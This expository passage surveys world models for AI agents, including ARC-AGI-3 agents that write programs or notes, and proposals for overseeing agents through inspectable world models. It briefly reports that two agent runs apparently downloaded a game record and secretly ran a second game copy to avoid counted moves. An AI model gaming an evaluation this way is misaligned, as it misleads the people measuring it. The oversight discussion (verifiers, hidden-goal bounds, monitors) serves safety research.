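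A model may need even less explicit structure when only the goal changes. DreamerV3, a widely used neural world model, learns to predict rewards, so those predictions become outdated when the goal changes. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) kept DreamerV3's dynamics neural but had the model calculate the reward using a formula based on a few named properties, such as the agent's coordinates. A person sets a new goal by replacing that formula.

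After training with a goal in one room, the model planned routes to a goal in the opposite room, or rearranged boxes in a new pattern, without further practice. Versions trained with the true properties at every step succeeded in 76% of tests. The same planner with a perfect simulator succeeded in 79%, so most of the failures came from the planner's limited search. In another test, the agents trained for the new goal entirely inside their world models. The modified model adapted to all five tasks, while DreamerV3, which had to learn the new rewards from relabelled recordings, adapted to only one.

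This seems to conflict with the failures Nam and colleagues found when they tested neural models on new tasks. The training data probably explains the difference. Nam and colleagues used recordings of an expert pursuing one goal, whereas Tamassia and colleagues started the agent in random positions, so their data covered much more of the map before the goal moved.

### Reading the state from pixels

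Nearly all the programs above start from a list of objects. In PoE-World, a separate program called OCAtari extracts this list from each video frame. OCAtari detected objects so unreliably that Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct it by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two games.

A model with correct rules can still make wrong predictions if it misreads the scene. If a network reads each cell of a 25-cell grid correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, even perfect rules will start from the wrong state 22% of the time. Andreoni and colleagues' second baseline had the same rules and labels as their own model but read the images less accurately, and its initial mistakes carried through every later step. LeWorldModel's predictions instead got worse as the rollout went on, although a simple probe could read the objects from its internal state almost perfectly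 at the start.

Their own network learned to read the images almost perfectly from as few as 50 recordings, using the rules and a few labels per recording, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. But the images were simple pictures of grids with every relevant object visible, and photographs of a cluttered kitchen would be much harder to read.

Another way to divide the work is to have code keep track of the world and a neural network render it. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent writes and revises the program that controls a virtual world, and a video model turns each state into realistic images. The video model then doesn't have to store where everything is, but this works only for worlds the program creates, since a robot in a real kitchen still has to get the state from its camera.

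### Chance and hidden facts

The loop of replay and repair doesn't work as well when the environment is random. A correct program for a die will usually fail a test that expects a particular roll, and a language model told to fix the mismatch may memorise the recorded rolls. Lehrach and colleagues avoid this by treating chance as an extra player whose moves appear in the recordings. Everything else is deterministic given the roll, so the tests work again. If the chance events aren't recorded, the program has to predict probabilities, as PoE-World and OneLife do.

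Games with hidden information are harder because the next state can depend on facts the agent can't see, such as the cards in an opponent's hand. Lehrach and colleagues therefore have the language model write a second function, which takes what the agent has seen and proposes a full history of the game, including the hidden cards. A test replays that history in the world model and checks that it produces the same observations. Passing the test shows that the proposed hand is possible, but not that the function proposes hands with the right probabilities. If an opponent bets heavily, a strong hand and a bluff may both be possible, and a good player needs to know which is more likely.

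In the easier version of this task, the training records show all the cards after each game. In the harder version, the agent never sees them, so its code can be tested only on whether it runs and reproduces the observations. Quite different sets of hidden rules can pass those tests, because many sequences of hidden events fit the same visible play.

### Rules outside the vocabulary

A Python program can express almost any rule about the variables it has, but it can't use a variable missing from its inputs. Suppose the door in the corridor has a timer and opens at every third step, but the robot's records contain only its cell, the door's cell and whether it has the key. With the same inputs, pushing right sometimes leaves the robot in cell 3 and sometimes moves it to cell 4, so no deterministic function of those inputs can match all the records. A probabilistic program could at best learn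 that the door is open a third of the time, and a planner using it would give each attempt a one-in-three chance of success. If the state included a step counter, the program could express the correct rule in one line.

Several of these systems run into this limit. PoE-World doesn't capture the exact physics of landing in Montezuma and instead predicts a general downward path. The model by Tamassia and colleagues can accept a new goal only if someone can state it in terms of the named properties. If those properties are the agent's coordinates, a user can't ask it to end up facing north, even though the neural part may well track direction. Andreoni and colleagues assume that people have supplied every relevant concept and a complete set of rules.

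A neural model that works from raw images has fewer of these gaps. If a small light on the door comes on just before the door opens, a network trained on the images could learn to predict the opening from the light. A program that receives only cell numbers can't use the light until someone notices it and adds it to the state.

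## What does an AI agent gain or lose when it must write its world model down?

In most of the tests so far, the agent started with a description of the rules, a list of objects or a stated goal. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, provides none of these. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions. The player has to find out by experiment what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win, and later levels add new mechanics. An agent can keep its model of the game in private reasoning, describe it in words or write it as a program, so the games can be used to measure what an agent loses by using each form.

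In ft09, the game that Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, use as their example, clicking a square changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and nearby squares indicate which colour it should have. On later levels, a click can also change neighbouring squares. An agent could write these two sentences in its notes, or it could write a program:

```
def click(colours, square, linked, palette):
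    for s in [square] + linked[square]:
        i = palette.index(colours[s])
        colours[s] = palette[(i + 1) % len(palette)]
    return colours
```

`linked` lists the other squares that each click changes, and `%` returns to the first colour after the last. An agent that has never clicked past the last colour could write a sentence that leaves open what happens next, but in a program it has to choose. In return, it can use the program to simulate thousands of clicks without using up any real ones.

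### Public and hidden games

The official score, relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the baseline. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

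RHAE counts an agent's actions but not its thinking. An agent can spend hours writing and testing a program between two moves without lowering its score, so the extra tokens, time and money that an elaborate written model requires don't affect the result.

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, with 183 levels, and keeps others hidden for official tests. The hidden games are harder. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on a hidden set. Both scores come from ARC Prize's official harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Developers can also tune their agents on the public games, and newer language models may have seen them in training.

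### Agents that write programs

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent keeps a Python program that predicts the next state, draws that state as a frame and searches for plans. After every edit, the agent should run a checker that replays its earlier attempts through the program and compares the predicted frames with the recorded ones. A controller regularly prompts the agent to simplify the code. The agent can pass a plan to an executor, which makes each move in both the program and the real game and stops at the first mismatch.

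With GPT-5.5, this agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov had to rebuild the harness because one early run appears to have downloaded a record of the game from the web, and another seems to have started a second copy of the game to try out moves without having them counted. The scores below exclude those runs.

OPINE-World, the system by Courtis and colleagues, keeps a program too, but also notes in English and a table of counts. For each type of object, action and situation, the table records how often each effect followed. If effect $e$ occurred $C(e)$ times in $n$ trials, and $m$ effects are possible, the system estimates its probability and then the overall uncertainty as

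$$\hat q(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n}, \qquad \eta = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_e \hat q(e)\log \hat q(e)$$

Suppose a block can either move or stay put when the player pushes it. Before any push, $\eta$ is 1. If blocks of this type have moved in all 10 pushes so far, it is 0.41, but if they moved five times and stayed put five times, it is 1 again. The games are deterministic, so mixed results mean the model is missing a distinction, perhaps between red and blue blocks. The system then looks for a property that separates the two outcomes and gives the agent a list of actions worth testing. Without the counts, the score on the public games fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and the agent completed 12 games instead of 20.

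The English notes hold ideas that are not ready for code, such as a suspicion that colour matters. When Courtis and colleagues removed the notes in a separate study of one demanding game, the agent needed more actions, rounds of program repair and tokens while it was still learning how the objects behaved. They also found that when they required every rule to belong to one type of object, the program predicted unseen transitions worse than under any other layout, even though writing it took more tokens on average. Some effects depend on several objects at once and don't fit such a layout. A regulation that imposed one standard format on all written world models could have a similar effect.

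Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a third system, Schema. It also writes the game's mechanics as a program, tests the program against the history of play and plans inside it. (Tycho, which Courtis and colleagues cite, is another system with programs as world models.)

| Agent | Language model | Score on public games |
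|---|---|---|
| Rodionov's first agent | GPT-5.4 | 41.3% |
| Rodionov's first agent | GPT-5.5 | 58.1% |
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% |
| Schema | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.4% |
| Schema | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 99.0% |

Schema's scores are higher because the team reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or more reasoning, and kept the better result.

The table can't show how much the programs contributed, because the systems also differ in their language models, prompts and memory. Courtis and colleagues compare their 78.4% with 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 alone, but the 1.5% appears to come from the hidden games, so the comparison exaggerates what their system adds.

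### One agent, four kinds of written model

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four variants of a simpler Codex agent to find out which parts of Rodionov's own design mattered.

The text variant must keep a short description of its world model in a file. The program variant must also maintain a working simulator and planning code, in any form. The simplified variant adds regular prompts to replace special cases with shared rules. The first level has one light prompt, and later levels usually have four in a row, three about the model and one about the planner. The verified variant gets the same prompts, plus templates for the program and checkers to run after every change. The main checker rebuilds the start of every recorded attempt, replays the recorded actions through the program, and requires all 4,096 cells of each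 settled frame to match. All four variants can run Python, so even the text variant can write throwaway scripts.

Each variant played each of the 25 public games once with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks. The table gives the score in per cent and, in brackets, the number of weighted tokens used, in millions. The weights follow OpenAI's prices, so an uncached input token counts as a sixth of an output token and a cached one as a sixtieth.

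| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplified program | Verified program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 (81) | 33.5 (66) | 30.6 (127) | 39.2 (148) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 (98) | 44.7 (104) | 53.1 (177) | 53.7 (204) |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 (63) | 51.2 (54) | 58.4 (138) | 65.6 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 (68) | 69.7 (74) | 73.1 (163) | 74.8 (222) |

Requiring the agent to write a program, with no further help, lowered the score in three of the four settings. The changes ranged from −7.7 to +4.1 points. Token use rose or fell by less than a fifth. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, maintaining a simulator took effort away from solving the game.

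The simplification prompts raised the score by 3 to 8 points in three settings and lowered it by 3 in the weakest one, GPT-5.4 at high effort. Rodionov had expected a drop like this, since repeatedly reorganising a model that is still half wrong can damage it. The gains fit the idea that simpler rules carry over better to new levels. But some of the benefit may come from extra thinking, because the prompts also gave the agent more turns to work on the game, and it used 1.7 to 2.6 times as many tokens as with the plain program.

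The verified program scored highest every time, beating text by 2 to 13 points while using 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens. These results are for the templates, checkers and instructions together, so they don't separate the effect of replaying old observations from that of having a ready-made structure.

With only one run per game, small differences mean little. On one game, r11l, the verified variant with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 4.8, while the text variant scored 90.6. If the verified variant had matched that score, its average would have been 3.4 points higher, which is more than its lead over text in that setting. The verified variant's first place in all four settings is more convincing than any single margin. If all four variants were equally good, one chosen in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first in every setting.

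A stronger model or more reasoning often mattered more than the form of the world model. For both language models, the text variant at extra-high effort scored at least as well as the verified program at high effort, while using a third fewer tokens with GPT-5.4 and two thirds fewer with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 with text at high effort also beat GPT-5.4 with a verified program at extra-high effort, 58.9% to 53.7%. It cost about three fifths as much at list prices, even though each GPT-5.5 token cost twice as much. A developer with a limited budget who cared only about the score would probably have spent it on more reasoning before verification.

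### With a stronger model

Rodionov later repeated the comparison between text and verified programs using GPT-5.6 Sol and an updated harness. The human baseline for all 183 levels totals 17,135 actions.

| Effort | Variant | Score | Levels unsolved | Actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high | Text | 92.3% | 5 | – | 32 |
| Extra high | Verified program | 99.0% | 0 | 8,347 | 91 |
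| Maximum | Text | 96.0% | 0 | 10,111 | 31 |
| Maximum | Verified program | 98.8% | 0 | 7,758 | 103 |

At maximum effort, text alone was enough to complete every level in 41% fewer actions than the baseline. The verified program saved another 2,353 actions but required about 31,000 weighted tokens for each action saved. That isn't worthwhile when an action is a click in a puzzle game, but it could be well worth it when an action is a laboratory experiment or an irreversible payment.

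GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so their training data may have included material about those games. Rodionov removed the games' names and every mention of ARC from the agent's environment, but a model might still recognise a game from its frames. If so, the results probably understate the value of a verified program, because an agent that remembers the rules has less need to work them out carefully.

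### When notes are the only memory

The text variant can't serve as a control for an agent that writes nothing, because it must also describe its world model. All four variants also kept their private reasoning from one move to the next, since Codex normally preserves it. Rodionov's experiment therefore measures what an agent loses by writing a better world model while still reasoning privately, and the agent could rely on ideas it never wrote in the file.

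A stricter rule would make the written model the agent's only memory, so a reader could see everything the agent carried from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) comes closest to testing this rule. It reports results on hidden games in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the "provider adapter" harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations.

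| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

ARC Prize's summary compares each harness's best score, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 60 at medium. Having only notes also made the runs 1.5 to 2.5 times as expensive.

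According to ARC Prize, Astra used its notes to turn unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, with logical rules and a shorthand it devised to track the state and plan moves. Nothing in the harness required this. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, reproduces a sample in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓)", which records the level and the direction a hub is pointing. Marcus calls the result vindicating but adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

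The loss of 36 to 60 points may be partly due to Astra's notes leaving out useful things it had worked out. If the notes had contained all of them, losing the rest would have lowered the score little. But the two harnesses also differ in several other ways, some of which OpenAI had described in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark.

OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its record of earlier moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so part of the gain may come from remembering past moves and frames, which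 an agent can keep in a readable log.

Training is another confound, because OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and a harness that removes it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. A model trained to leave complete notes for itself might lose much less when that reasoning is removed. The official harness also had no tools, so a model could write down a rule but couldn't run it as a program. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply to OpenAI that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons between companies fair. That is sensible for a leaderboard, but it means the standard harness wasn't designed to measure how well an agent can work from a written model.

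The gap could also understate how much an agent loses when it must write its world model down. Even in the standard harness, the model reasons privately before each move, and it would lose that too if all its reasoning had to be readable. Scores with the adapter are also so close to 100% that the benchmark can hardly measure any further advantage from private memory.

### Does the gap have to be so large?

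GPT-5.6 Sol's results in different set-ups suggest that readable files and tools can help a language model a lot. All of these results are at maximum effort on the public games.

| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning kept, old messages summarised | 38.3% |
| Codex with a text model | 96.0% |
| Codex with a verified program | 98.8% |

The largest step by far, 58 points, is between OpenAI's corrected harness and Rodionov's text variant. Both preserve private reasoning, so that can't explain the step. Rodionov's agent had Python, files that lasted for the whole game, instructions to maintain a world model, and a controller that prompted it to continue. Nobody has tested which of these mattered most.

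OPINE-World comes closer to working from written records alone. At every stage, Courtis and colleagues clear the context of the component that writes the program, so it depends on the notes, counts and code from earlier stages. The system still completed 20 of the 25 public games, with a language model weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap also varies greatly between language models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists a further score for Claude Fable 5.2. That score is listed without a harness, but it presumably comes from an adapter because it is so far above Fable's standard result.

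| Model | Standard harness | With reasoning preserved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |

The three models score almost equally when their reasoning is preserved, but the best scores 31 points more than the worst when they have only their own notes. If having to write things down lowered scores by a fixed amount, all three would drop by about the same, so the differences more likely reflect how well each model takes notes, or how well it performs in a harness it wasn't trained for. The drop also seems to be shrinking. The best OpenAI score in the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November, although part of that rise must come from models that are better at the games in general.

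Rodionov's harness already starts a new conversation when Codex crashes, and the agent then has to reconstruct the situation from its files and the game. Restarting the conversation deliberately after every level, with both text and verified programs, would be a fairly easy and direct test of how much of its knowledge the agent had written down. Running the test on hidden games would rule out most help from memorised solutions.

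### A record instead of a model

An agent can also record what happened without writing down the rules. Faisal reports that in the winning research paper of ARC Prize's 2026 contest, Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar design in which a log outside the model stores the history and the agent retrieves only the parts it needs. The research behind it found that this design used between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that Schema and another specialised system, WorldModeler, used to reach similar scores.

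So a maintained program can cost four to six times as much as a searchable log without improving the score. A person can read the log, but it contains only events. The transition rule stays in the network, so anyone who wants to know what the agent expects from a new action has to ask the agent or infer the rule from the log.

Small models can benefit from code as well. Entries to ARC Prize's contest must run offline and are tested on hidden games. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its mid-year prize to The Duck, an entry by Tufa Labs in which a small open language model plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the final contest with 72.6%, according to Faisal. The Duck uses code as it plays and doesn't have to maintain a world model, so its success is evidence for giving agents a programming language but is little evidence on whether to require them to keep a complete simulator.

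### Costs outside the games

ARC-AGI-3 suits written world models unusually well. The agent receives the exact colour of every cell, so it doesn't have to interpret a camera image. The games don't advance while it thinks, and Rodionov's agents took a median of 4 hours and 26 minutes per game and up to 53 hours. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a checker can require predictions to match results exactly. A random environment would need a statistical test, which takes more data and catches errors later. OPINE-World's table of counts also relies on determinism, because it treats mixed results as a sign of a missing distinction, when in a random environment they might be chance.

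The rules of a game are also few enough to write down completely. A purchasing agent at a company deals with suppliers, contracts and colleagues whose behaviour doesn't follow a short list of rules, and much of what a language model knows about them comes from its training on human text. ARC Prize restricts its games to "core knowledge", such as the idea of an object, so that players don't need this kind of background. Putting background knowledge into a readable model therefore takes almost no effort for these games, but for office work it could take more effort than any other part of writing the model.

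Marcus expects Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and to do best where a computer can check the answer. Rodionov leaves open how the benefits and drawbacks of written models would change in longer, noisier or less structured environments. He proposes repeating the comparison on AGI Maze, a set of tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state but still has fixed rules to discover.

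## How could people use an agent's inspectable world model to oversee it?

In the ARC games, only the agent used its written world model. When an agent spends a company's money or runs a laboratory, the people responsible for it could use the model too. They could compare the model's predictions with what happened, check what it predicts for a plan before the agent acts, test conditions that should always hold, look for variables the agent ignores, and edit any incorrect rules. These checks catch different errors, and several of them can miss a serious error.

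### A shop that sells strawberries

Suppose an AI agent orders strawberries for a shop and chooses its orders by simulating them in a ten-line program:

```
PRICE, COST, FEE = 30, 20, 100    # dollars per crate sold, crate bought, delivery

def step(stock, due, cash, order, demand):
    stock = stock + due            # yesterday's order arrives
    sold = min(stock, demand)
    stock = stock - sold
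    cash = cash + PRICE * sold - COST * order
    if order > 0:
        cash = cash - FEE
    due = order
    return stock, due, cash
```

The program leaves out spoilage. In the real shop, a fifth of the crates left over each evening are rotten by morning. If customers want 30 crates a day, three ways of ordering for ten days work out as follows:

| Order | Profit in the program | Real profit |
|---|---|---|
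| 30 crates every day | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 60 crates every second day | $2,500 | $1,600 |
| 300 crates at once | $2,900 | −$1,070 |

The agent picks the order with the highest predicted profit, which is the only one that loses money. Until now, the shop has bought 30 crates a day and sold them all. An overseer could try these checks:

| Check | Does it find the missing spoilage? |
|---|---|
| Replay the shop's past records | No |
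| Test that stock never falls below zero | No |
| Test that every delivered crate is either sold or in stock | No |
| Ask for the predicted profit of the 300-crate order | No |
| Ask for the predicted stock on each day of that order | Yes, if the reader knows strawberries |
| List the database columns that the program ignores | Yes, if the shop records use-by dates |
| Count the crates after the first night | Yes, but the shop has already paid |

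Replaying the records doesn't reveal the error because every recorded day ended with no stock, so nothing could spoil. The 300-crate order takes the program outside those conditions, and more records of days like these wouldn't help. Even records of days with leftovers might not reveal the error. If the shop's stock system calculates stock as deliveries minus sales, as the program does, its figures will match the program's even when fruit has spoiled.

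Whoever wrote the test that every delivered crate is either sold or in stock also forgot spoilage, so the faulty program passes this sensible-sounding test and a correct one would fail it.

Asking about the plan works only if the answer is detailed enough. A predicted profit of $2,900 looks good, but the daily stock shows that the shop would sell its last 30 crates on the tenth day. Listing the columns the model ignores takes less expertise, and a program can do it. But the program would flag the delivery driver's name as well as the use-by date, so a person still has to decide which columns matter.

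The repair is to add one line, `stock = 0.8 * stock`, after the line that subtracts sales. The program's predictions then match the real profits, and if the agent actually plans with the program, it goes back to daily orders. Someone has to estimate the 0.8, but leaving ten crates overnight would give a rough figure and cost at most $200.

### Proving that a plan is safe

Nobody can read every plan of an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking them automatically, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI can remain a black box, because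 its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

The shop's specification might be that it must not lose money over ten days of trading. A verifier could easily prove that the 300-crate order meets this specification, since the program predicts a profit. The proof would be valid, but it would only cover what happens in the program, and the real shop would still lose $1,070.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. A cautious program could allow for anything from none to a fifth of the leftovers spoiling each night, and the verifier would have to check the whole range. The 300-crate order makes about $280 if a tenth spoils but loses money if a fifth does, so the verifier would reject it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same technique, called nondeterminism,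 for human behaviour, which may be too complex to model both readably and accurately. The model then specifies a set of possible behaviours without predicting which one will occur. These precautions don't help if nobody thinks to include spoilage in the model.

The guarantee should also reflect the chance that the model is wrong, which compounds over time. If that chance is at most 0.1% a day, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for a year is safe in the real world with a probability of at least 69%. People have to estimate the daily chance from experience, which is hardest in conditions that nobody has recorded.

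Another safeguard is to monitor the system as it runs and switch to a trustworthy backup when the model's predictions fail. The shop could fall back on its old rule of 30 crates a day. Turning off a self-driving car's controller would be dangerous, so its backup has to bring the car to a safe state.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. A trained black-box simulator is level 1. A causal model that human experts have fully audited is level 3, and one proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics is level 4. Level 5 has no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Probabilistic programs written by a language model could reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. The audit is probably the step most likely to catch that a model leaves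 out spoilage, because experts know things that aren't in the shop's records.

The proposed applications vary greatly in difficulty. A world model for translating code between programming languages has to describe only the program's possible inputs and what an attacker could do. A world model for stabilising the climate would have to predict how the climate responds to interventions that nobody has tried.

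ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked when the paper came out, lists the teams in its Safeguarded AI programme on its *Funded projects* page. Their fields include category theory (a branch of mathematics), formal verification and the integration of such systems into society. Some working agents already have parts of the design. For example, Rodionov's verified game agents have a written model and a checker, but the checker compares the model with past frames and does not prove anything about the agent's next plan.

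### A predictor without goals

Scientist AI is a proposal for a world model with no agent attached. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. One generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of uncertainty. People could use the system for research, or as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

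Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design. Before training, software separates facts from claims. If a supplier writes that strawberries keep for two weeks, the training data record that the supplier wrote this, and whether it's true remains an open question. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that such statements are true. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the answer, and the system averages over them. With a single statement $z$, the probability that the 300-crate order loses money is

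$$P(\text{loss}) = P(\text{loss}\mid z)\,P(z) + P(\text{loss}\mid \text{not } z)\,P(\text{not } z)$$

Let $z$ be "a fifth of the leftovers spoil each night". Suppose the Predictor gives $z$ a probability of 0.9, and gives a loss a probability of 0.95 if $z$ is true and 0.05 if it isn't. The overall probability of a loss is then 0.86. An overseer who reads $z$ learns why the order is risky, which they couldn't learn from the shop's own program.

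The Predictor is still a neural world model, however. A person can read the statements, but the probabilities come from the network's weights, so there is no transition rule to check or edit. Oversight then depends on the Predictor being honest, and the 2026 paper is mainly an argument that it would be. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, only for how well it explains a fixed set of data. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

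$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The team argues that $R$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that $C$ is small because nothing in training rewards that coordination. These are assumptions about real training runs, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

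The theorem covers only hidden goals in the Predictor, not deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or mistakes due to missing data. A Predictor that had never learned about spoilage would therefore be safe in the theorem's sense and still approve the order. The theorem also doesn't show that a Scientist AI would predict as well as a conventional model trained with the same computing power, although LawZero states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper treats competitive performance as depending on separate assumptions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one component of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

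Scientist AI was still mostly theory in late 2026. The July paper lists requirements for the software that separates facts from claims but does not give a complete algorithm. In November, LawZero's *Research* page listed the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview, and a study of whether language models notice changes to their own activations. None of these describes a trained Scientist AI. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million in funding. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

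### Reading only what the AI knows

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people could make an advanced AI safe if they could read and edit everything it knows about the world, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. People usually care about abstract things, such as a patient's health, but train AI on things they can measure, such as answers to a questionnaire. With a readable world model, they could find the AI's concept of health and train the AI to aim for that. They could also discard everything except the world model and build a new decision-maker on top of it.

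Ruthenis expects the world model to be easier to read than the rest of the AI, for two reasons. First, useful concepts may be features of the world, so that different learners arrive at the same ones (the natural abstraction hypothesis). Second, many parts of the AI have to use the world model. This should push the world model, unlike habits and values, towards a consistent format that people could decode all at once.

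Ruthenis acknowledges that the evidence from current networks is mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when the topic was Rome. A model that stored its facts about Rome in one place should have done both. Ruthenis thinks that more capable AI will have a more unified world model, or that researchers haven't yet looked in the right way. The orbit transformer that Vafa and colleagues tested is another reason for caution, because it predicted the motion of planets accurately without a consistent law of force.

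Ruthenis's 2025 *Research Agenda* proposes to avoid having to decode a network by compressing a large, varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people know, such as Python. The shortest description should never store the same information twice, so Ruthenis expects it to be a hierarchy that explains bodies in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. He accepts that symbolic learning methods have failed, so the search for this description need not be symbolic.

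Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is learning a high-level concept from many examples of its parts, and he considered the theory for this well developed in September 2025. The second is recognising a known concept in an unfamiliar form, which he had not yet formalised. The third is sorting raw data into sets of comparable examples, for which he had only preliminary ideas. The agenda was still a plan, with no working system. He estimated that it would take three to five years, or under a decade at worst, and put his own costs at $40,000 a year.

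### Does the checker have to be as good as the AI?

A readable model is little help in overseeing an AI that predicts much better than it does. Suppose the agent also has a neural network that correctly predicts a festival tomorrow and demand for 300 crates. The strawberry program still uses a figure of 30 customers, so it predicts a loss even with the spoilage rule. An overseer who trusts the program would then block a very profitable order. After a few such mistakes, people would probably start to ignore the program.

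Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs to predict only what the specification mentions, and not always precisely. Enforcing a rule that the shop may spend at most $1,000 a day requires no forecast of demand, because the rule just limits orders to 45 crates. The guarantee is exact, but the limit also rules out the festival order. They also argue that accurate world models are possible because an AI capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans must have one. But that model could exist only in the AI's weights, so the argument doesn't show that an accurate model can be readable.

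A less accurate checker can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 5% of yes-or-no predictions wrong and a readable model gets 10% wrong, independently of each other. They disagree in 14% of cases, and the readable model is wrong in about two thirds of these, but investigating every disagreement would still catch 90% of the agent's errors. In weather forecasting, for example, neural networks are better than physics-based models at predicting ordinary weather, but the physics ensemble was better at predicting the peak winds of cyclones. If the agent writes the readable model itself, however, both may well leave out the same things, and the checker would then miss more of the agent's errors.

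### Who would read it all?

Developers can buy more computing power to train a larger network, but they can't buy a similar increase in how fast a person reads. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need more than a year to read the 376,578 lines of the atmosphere model that Kochkov and colleagues mention. If world models kept growing with computing power, people could inspect only a shrinking fraction of them.

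Ruthenis replies that the learning process has to discover the world's structure anyway, and that translating it into a readable language adds only a fixed overhead. As with Kolmogorov complexity, that overhead is the length of an interpreter between the two languages.

This argument works for the length of a model but not for the effort of understanding it. A few lines of Python can run a neural network, because the network's arithmetic is simple. Adding a trillion weights to those lines gives a Python program that makes exactly the same predictions as the network and is no easier to read than the network.

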